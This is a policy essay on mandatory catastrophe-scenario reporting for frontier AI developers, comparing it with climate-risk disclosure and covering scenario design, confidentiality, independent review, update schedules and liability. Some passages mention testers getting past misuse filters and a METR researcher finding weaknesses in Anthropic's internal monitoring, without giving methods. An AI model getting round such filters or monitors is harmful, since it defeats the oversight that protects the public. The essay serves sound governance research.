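Many people will object that a figure like 0.001 looks scientific but is mostly guesswork, and some specialists share this worry. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants warned that adding detail to a model with poor data can create "a false sense of accuracy". Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result, and nobody can check it against past cases because the catastrophes being modelled have not happened. Touzet and colleagues favour using numbers but warn that people tend to give them too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Readers of British pension funds' climate reports were at risk of trusting the small losses in them too much for the same reason.

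The usual reply is that verbal estimates involve just as much guesswork and make it harder to see. Murray and colleagues point out in their methods paper that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders have to review it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Numbers also help experts see where they disagree.

Readers can find a discrepancy in the ransomware model only because the researchers published their working. The researchers calculated one of their three estimates of attempts per group, 350 a year, by dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10 per cent. The model's own success rate turned out to be 6.4 per cent, which would have given about 550. The difference may not matter much, since the researchers gave more weight to another estimate.

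Some steps can also be checked before any catastrophe happens. In the invented example, the milder version implies 0.1 successful attacks a year of any size, and the harsher version implies 1.2. If two years passed without a successful attack, the harsher version would look doubtful, because the chance of that is only about 9 per cent under the harsher version, compared with 82 per cent under the milder one. This check works only if someone notices the attacks and establishes that the criminals used the model. Jackson and colleagues note that incident records often lack this information.

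Estimates of biological risk are harder to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that estimates for cyberattacks can draw on records of breaches and software flaws, whereas deliberate biological attacks have been very rare and differ widely from one another. The probabilities for each stage are therefore structured expert opinion that cannot be tested against a record of outcomes. A developer could still publish the chain of events and the experts' ranges, but it would have less reason to multiply the probabilities into one figure.

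This is a strong objection to publishing a single number, but a much weaker one to publishing a range with the reasons for it. The precision a developer needs also depends on the decision. A rough estimate may be enough to choose which safeguard to improve first, because two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues suggest that developers may need cautious assumptions and upper estimates to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. In the invented example, that means comparing 0.06 with the limit, even if the developer thinks the true figure is lower.

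They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Disagreement between the models would show which assumptions matter, and agreement would justify more confidence, but only if the models are reasonably independent. Much of the published work on AI risk modelling comes from SaferAI, whose staff also helped write the workshop paper. If every developer adopted the same method and the same simulated experts, their reports could agree closely because they shared a source, as the reports of pension schemes that used the same consultant did.

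## Which climate lessons carry over to frontier AI, and the design choices they bear on

No country has yet clearly required AI developers to publish scenarios, so anyone designing such a requirement has to draw on other fields. Climate regulators have several years' experience with companies that would rather publish something bland. An AI law has to work on developers like that, since those that want to publish useful catastrophe scenarios can already do so.

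Several authors have drawn lessons for AI from other fields. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) looks at nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* covers nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends borrowing from whichever field shares a given feature of AI risk, such as cybersecurity for human attackers and environmental assessment for harm to society. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, climate finance adviser Dan Firger draws on climate disclosure itself, but his advice is for investors. Recommendations below without a named author are inferences from the climate record, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

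### Who writes the scenarios

Companies that chose their own climate scenarios often chose mild ones, while those that used a standard set all inherited its errors. Central banks could at least build a standard set, because climate science gave them a common starting point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes agreed ranges for how much a given amount of emissions will warm the planet.

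AI has nothing comparable. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what AI models can do and what dangers they pose. A large group of experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of about 30 governments. The report can help a developer decide which risks to consider, but it doesn't provide an agreed way to estimate expected harm from a model's test results.

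Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that climate researchers mostly know which harms to look for and have models of them, but nobody has yet thought of some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. An analyst who considers only past events will tend to assume that the worst one so far is the worst possible. Writing scenarios helps people imagine more events, whose risks they can then try to estimate.

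A regulator could not write a complete set of AI scenarios, and developers know their own models best. But leaving the choice of scenarios entirely to developers would repeat the weakness of IFRS S2. It would be better for the regulator to write two or three common scenarios and for each developer to add others based on its own tests.

The United States already does something similar for terrorism insurance. Carpenter and colleagues describe a federal programme that sends insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack on an American city, including the date and street corner, and asks how much they would lose. Insurers do not choose the scenario, so they cannot pick an easy one.

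Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write AI catastrophe scenarios in the same way, and that a separate group with insurance experience estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Separating the two jobs also guards against alarmism, because the estimators have no stake in a scenario and can judge it nearly impossible. So far the scheme exists only as a mathematical model, and the estimators would have no past cases to check their estimates against.

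Common scenarios would let a regulator compare developers, as the Bank of England compared banks. Suppose five developers are given the same scenario, in which a gang attacks a software supplier. Four put the chance that their safeguards fail at about 10 per cent, and the fifth puts it at 0.1 per cent. The fifth has either much better safeguards or much weaker testers, so the regulator knows which developer to inspect. The regulator should also change the scenarios each round, because otherwise developers will prepare for the exercise rather than the real risks. It should take advice from more than one research group, so that one mistaken study doesn't distort every report.

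When developers choose which risks to list, readers need a way to check what was left out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first risk report, proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", where Anthropic would explain why it omitted each risk, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Climate reports would have benefited from the same section, because a reader could not tell whether the jam maker had examined drought and dismissed it or had never thought about it.

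### How severe a scenario has to be

New Zealand required a scenario with at least 3°C of warming, but a company could still describe a 3°C world that barely harmed it. An AI rule can avoid this problem by setting a minimum level of harm for the scenario. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk already provide a suitable level. The rule could require each developer to describe the most likely way its model could contribute to an incident that severe.

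This works like a reverse stress test. The developer may conclude that the incident is extremely improbable, but it has to show its reasoning and cannot drop the scenario by calling it unforeseeable.

If the rule set only a minimum level of harm, a developer could still get around it by writing a scenario in which a dozen unlikely failures coincide, then dismissing it as too unlikely. The rule should therefore also require one harsh assumption, and the most useful is probably that the developer's main safeguard has failed. In the invented cyberattack example, removing the safeguards raises the milder estimate from 0.001 to 0.02 catastrophes a year. Readers can see from these figures that the developer is relying on its safeguards to cut the risk twentyfold, so any doubt about the safeguards matters a great deal.

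The assumption is also realistic, as Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap showed. In the United States, a conditional calculation like this should be easier to defend in court than a forecast.

### Whether a result must lead to action

The banks in the Bank of England's exercise proposed much the same plans whichever scenario they were given. Climate pledges, too, often lack specific plans to carry them out. CFA Institute's *A New Focus for Investor Climate Commitments* cites a 2024 review by the Transition Pathway Initiative, which found that only 5 per cent of companies in high-emitting sectors had quantified a strategy for cutting their emissions and only 2 per cent planned to phase out investment in carbon-intensive assets.

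Inaction is harder to excuse in AI than in climate because a frontier developer creates the hazard it reports on. The developer can delay a model, restrict who uses it or decide not to build it, whereas the jam maker cannot stop a drought. Amodei similarly describes the size of AI risk in general as "something we could change with our actions".

A company also has less incentive to act on a hazard it creates. A jam maker that finds a second fruit supplier protects its own profits, but a developer that holds back a model loses sales to its rivals while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The link between analysis and action was weak in climate disclosure and will probably be weaker in AI unless the rule itself connects the two.

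A modest rule could apply "comply or explain" to the developer's response instead of its analysis. For each scenario, the developer would name a measurable trigger and state what it will do when the trigger is reached, and how quickly. If it plans to do nothing, it would have to say so publicly and give a reason. Carpenter and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a useful scenario must contain at least one event somebody could prevent, because otherwise it gives no guidance on reducing the danger.

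A stronger rule would let the government impose consequences. Anthropic's legislative framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), sets out several ways to do this. Under one, an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models if the developer's own assessment, or an independent one, found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Basing consequences on a developer's own risk assessment has the same flaw as basing capital charges on banks' own climate estimates. If a developer lost a product launch because it had estimated 0.06 catastrophes a year, it would have a reason to estimate 0.001 the next time. Consequences should depend on evidence a developer cannot change by revising its estimates, such as a test that someone else runs, a confirmed attack or an outside reviewer's finding.

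### What to publish and what to keep confidential

In Britain, publication brought climate risks to boards' attention, but it also made some company divisions reluctant to report their worst cases. Publication is riskier in AI because criminals can use a developer's report to plan crimes, whereas disclosing a company's exposure to drought does not make a drought more likely to hit it.

Competitors will also read a developer's risk disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a developer revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. The disclosure could therefore increase the risk it describes.

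The public has a stronger claim to AI risk scenario reports than to most climate reports, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not investors. That limits what securities law can achieve. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the SEC's existing system and draws lessons from its cybersecurity rules. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Policy Note Proposes Framework for AI Governance*, the plan includes a standing section on AI in the annual 10-K and a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies file to report important events. Firger also advises working through financial regulators, since the Financial Stability Board's sponsorship gave the TCFD much of its authority.

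These proposals would help with AI risks that could cost a company money but would do much less about harm to outsiders. Firger acknowledges that the lack of an accepted measure for AI comparable to greenhouse gas emissions is another obstacle.

Different readers need different versions of a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments the most information, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive information about dangers, incidents and safeguards, but not about how the model was built. A developer that shared no information would receive none from other developers.

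The invented cyberattack scenario could be divided like this.

| Part of the analysis | Public version | Version for the regulator and outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | A gang breaks into a software supplier and disrupts its customers | The kinds of software and the techniques involved |
| The safeguard | How often testers got past it | How they did so |
| The estimate | The range for each step and for the total | Each expert's answers and the full calculation |
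| The response | The trigger, the action and the deadline | The same, with the monitoring records |

Developers can publish scenarios in general terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one that already publishes a list of threat scenarios for each area of risk and keeps them general for security reasons.

Deciding how much a developer may withhold is harder. Anthropic's framework proposes a demanding standard, under which someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has seen everything. Anthropic's own August report fell short of this standard. It told readers only that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two, so a reader could reasonably have guessed 1.3, well below the private estimate.

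In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that a company publish its redaction policy and flag any redaction that hides important evidence about risk. Named outsiders with no financial ties to AI companies would then say whether each redaction was reasonable. Jacob Charnock and colleagues add that some information loses its commercial value quickly, so a developer could give it to regulators immediately and publish it after a short delay.

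### Who checks the work, and with what access

New Zealand's regulator read climate statements without the records behind them, so it could not tell whether the statements matched what the companies did. The Bank of England had only 18 firms to examine, so it could rework parts of their calculations, and it found that the firms had understated some losses.

Frontier AI is closer to the Bank's situation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

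A rough calculation shows how much difference the number of companies makes. METR's study of automated research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks:

*2.5 staff × 11 weeks = 27.5 staff-weeks*

Repeating METR's review twice a year at five developers would take 275 staff-weeks, or about six people working 46 weeks a year. METR examined only one kind of risk, so reviewing four might take 24 people. It would take about 800 people to review a single risk in the same depth, once a year, at the 1,350 British groups that the government expected its climate rule to cover. Nobody could have reviewed climate reports that closely, but a modest government office could do so for frontier AI if it could hire the experts and get access.

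A reviewer with access to a company's systems can find weaknesses that they could not find by reading a report. For example, Jacob Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.

Under Anthropic's proposed framework, an independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and put questions to the developer, which would have to answer them. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect trade secrets, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism. To keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

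Greenblatt would ideally have outsiders write the report, working inside the company with the same access as an employee. He concedes that managers might then share less bad news internally, in case it ended up in the report.

A well-designed review still depends on the staff who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testing missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed, the requirement would therefore only delay releases briefly.

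Reviewers also need to know what has already gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about which incidents count may be part of the reason. Reviewers who never hear about successful attacks cannot check a developer's estimate of how often they occur. The power to demand incident records is therefore as important as the report itself.

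### How often to update it

Companies can leave a climate scenario analysis unchanged for several years, which is tolerable because the climate changes slowly. New AI models arrive every few months and can quickly make earlier risk calculations obsolete, according to AI Frontiers.

Suppose a developer starts the year with an estimate of 0.001 catastrophes a year and has promised to stay below 0.01. It releases four models during the year, and each doubles the chance that an attack succeeds:

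*0.001 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.016*

The fourth release takes the developer past its limit, while its annual report still shows a risk sixteen times lower.

Anthropic's framework calls for a risk report at least every six months, the same interval the EU Code normally sets for updates on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that its proposal would go further than California's and New York's laws. For models used inside a company, Jacob Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting certain test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

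Reports can be too frequent, since a team that has to rewrite ten scenarios every month will start copying last month's text. A sensible compromise would be a full analysis every six months, with a short notice whenever one of its stated assumptions fails, for instance when testers get past the misuse filter more often than expected. The fixed schedule is still necessary because a company may use a powerful model internally for a long time without releasing it.

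### Liability for honest bad news

Fear of lawsuits encouraged boilerplate in climate reports, so the SEC planned a safe harbour for scenario analysis and New Zealand proposed to ease liability. This fear is likely to be greater in AI. The jam maker's admission that one drought could ruin it mostly worries its own investors, but if an AI developer admits that testers often get past its misuse filter, the victims of a later attack can use that admission in court.

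Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously, and suggest safe harbours like those in environmental and financial regulation. Anthropic's framework proposes a stricter approach, under which compliance with a federal regime would not by itself give a company immunity or a safe harbour under other laws.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law protects developers from liability for their estimates but not for their conduct. Suppose a developer reports that testers got past its filter in 7 per cent of trials, releases the model anyway, and criminals use it to cause $1 billion in damage. A narrow safe harbour would stop people from suing because an honest, well-supported estimate had turned out too low. The victims could still argue that releasing a model with such a filter was careless. New Zealand's proposal to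 protect even unsubstantiated statements would go too far here, because developers would have less reason to gather evidence.

It is harder to decide whether the victims should be able to use the report as evidence. If they can, lawyers will tone down the next report, but otherwise the victims lose the best record of what the developer knew. Letting them use it seems fairer, provided that a developer cannot escape blame by choosing not to look for risks.

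Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found that a tugboat's operators had breached their duty of care by not having a working radio. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court ruled this way because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend skipping an inexpensive safety test by saying that its rivals had skipped it too.

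Research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures continued as normal. A duty to report AI risk scenarios would encourage the same behaviour if companies were penalised only for reporting bad news. Penalties for skipping tests or misleading reviewers should therefore be much larger than any loss a company suffers from reporting a weakness. Anthropic's framework would make fines rise with worldwide revenue and repeated violations, and would protect employees who report concerns.

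Honest records may also help the developer. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough documentation of safety governance can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make the operator easier to insure.

### The case against a scenario duty

The most troubling objection to the reporting duty, which remains even with all these design choices, is that it could give false comfort. British pension schemes' small loss estimates may have falsely reassured their trustees. A developer could similarly use a polished scenario with a low final figure to reassure politicians and carry on.

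Greenblatt raises a version of this objection to safety cases. He says asking researchers to argue that a model is safe makes them think like advocates, especially if the company would go ahead whatever they wrote. He prefers a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides.

Greenblatt also describes a drawback of that answer. A safety case requires the developer to prove its model safe, whereas thin evidence in a risk report can sound like permission to proceed, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. He replies that companies would respond to a demand for safety cases by writing bad ones, which would not provoke anyone to act. He still thinks developers should admit when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety. A rule could require every scenario report to include that admission when it applies, which would keep some of the burden of proof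 on the developer.

**Cost and diverted staff.** Money is unlikely to be a serious problem for companies this large, but skilled people are scarce. If a developer wrote ten scenarios twice a year, and each scenario required five specialists working half-time for a month, the work would occupy about four people full time. A company with 200 safety staff could manage that easily, but one with 20 would lose a fifth of its safety staff's time.

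Limiting the number of scenarios would reduce the reporting work for safety teams, as would an agreement between the EU and the American states to accept the same report. Outside estimators, of the kind Carpenter and colleagues propose, could also do part of the work. Safety teams would need to do some of this work anyway, since they have to analyse how a catastrophe might happen before they can decide which safeguard to improve.

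Critics could also accuse supporters of a scenario-reporting duty of regulatory capture. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected the June proposals to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The usual answer is a size threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that train models above the EU's computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a rich newcomer with few customers. Legislators should still not rely on one developer's draft for the details.

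Voluntary reporting would avoid these costs, but earlier research on climate and cybersecurity filings, cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, found that companies often played down their risks until regulators forced them to be more open.

**Better uses of political effort.** Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk would rather have compulsory tests, licences or liability than scenario reporting. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, who had mostly campaigned for transparency rules, concluded in June that they were no longer enough and called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. A test measures what a model can do, a licence can keep it off the market, and liability makes the developer pay for harm. The climate studies partly support this preference, because there is better evidence that companies respond to published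 measurements than that they respond to their own scenarios.

However, none of these tools removes the need for scenarios. A tester has to decide which abilities are dangerous and what score is too high, and a licensing office needs grounds for refusing a licence. AI Frontiers argues that developers who skip full scenarios can underestimate the risk by ignoring attackers' motives, or overestimate it by ignoring the practical obstacles they would face.

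Liability is also limited by what a developer can pay, which matters most in the worst cases. A developer with $20 billion in assets could cover at most a tenth of $200 billion in damage, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful. Nuclear law has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues note that the United States caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which doesn't limit the damage an accident could cause.

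These replies show that somebody has to analyse scenarios, but not that publishing them makes anyone safer. Nothing in the climate record suggests that a scenario report alone would achieve as much as independent tests backed by the power to delay a release. The report would be more useful alongside those tests, because testers could use it to decide what to look for, and outsiders could see whether the tests covered the dangers the developer had described.
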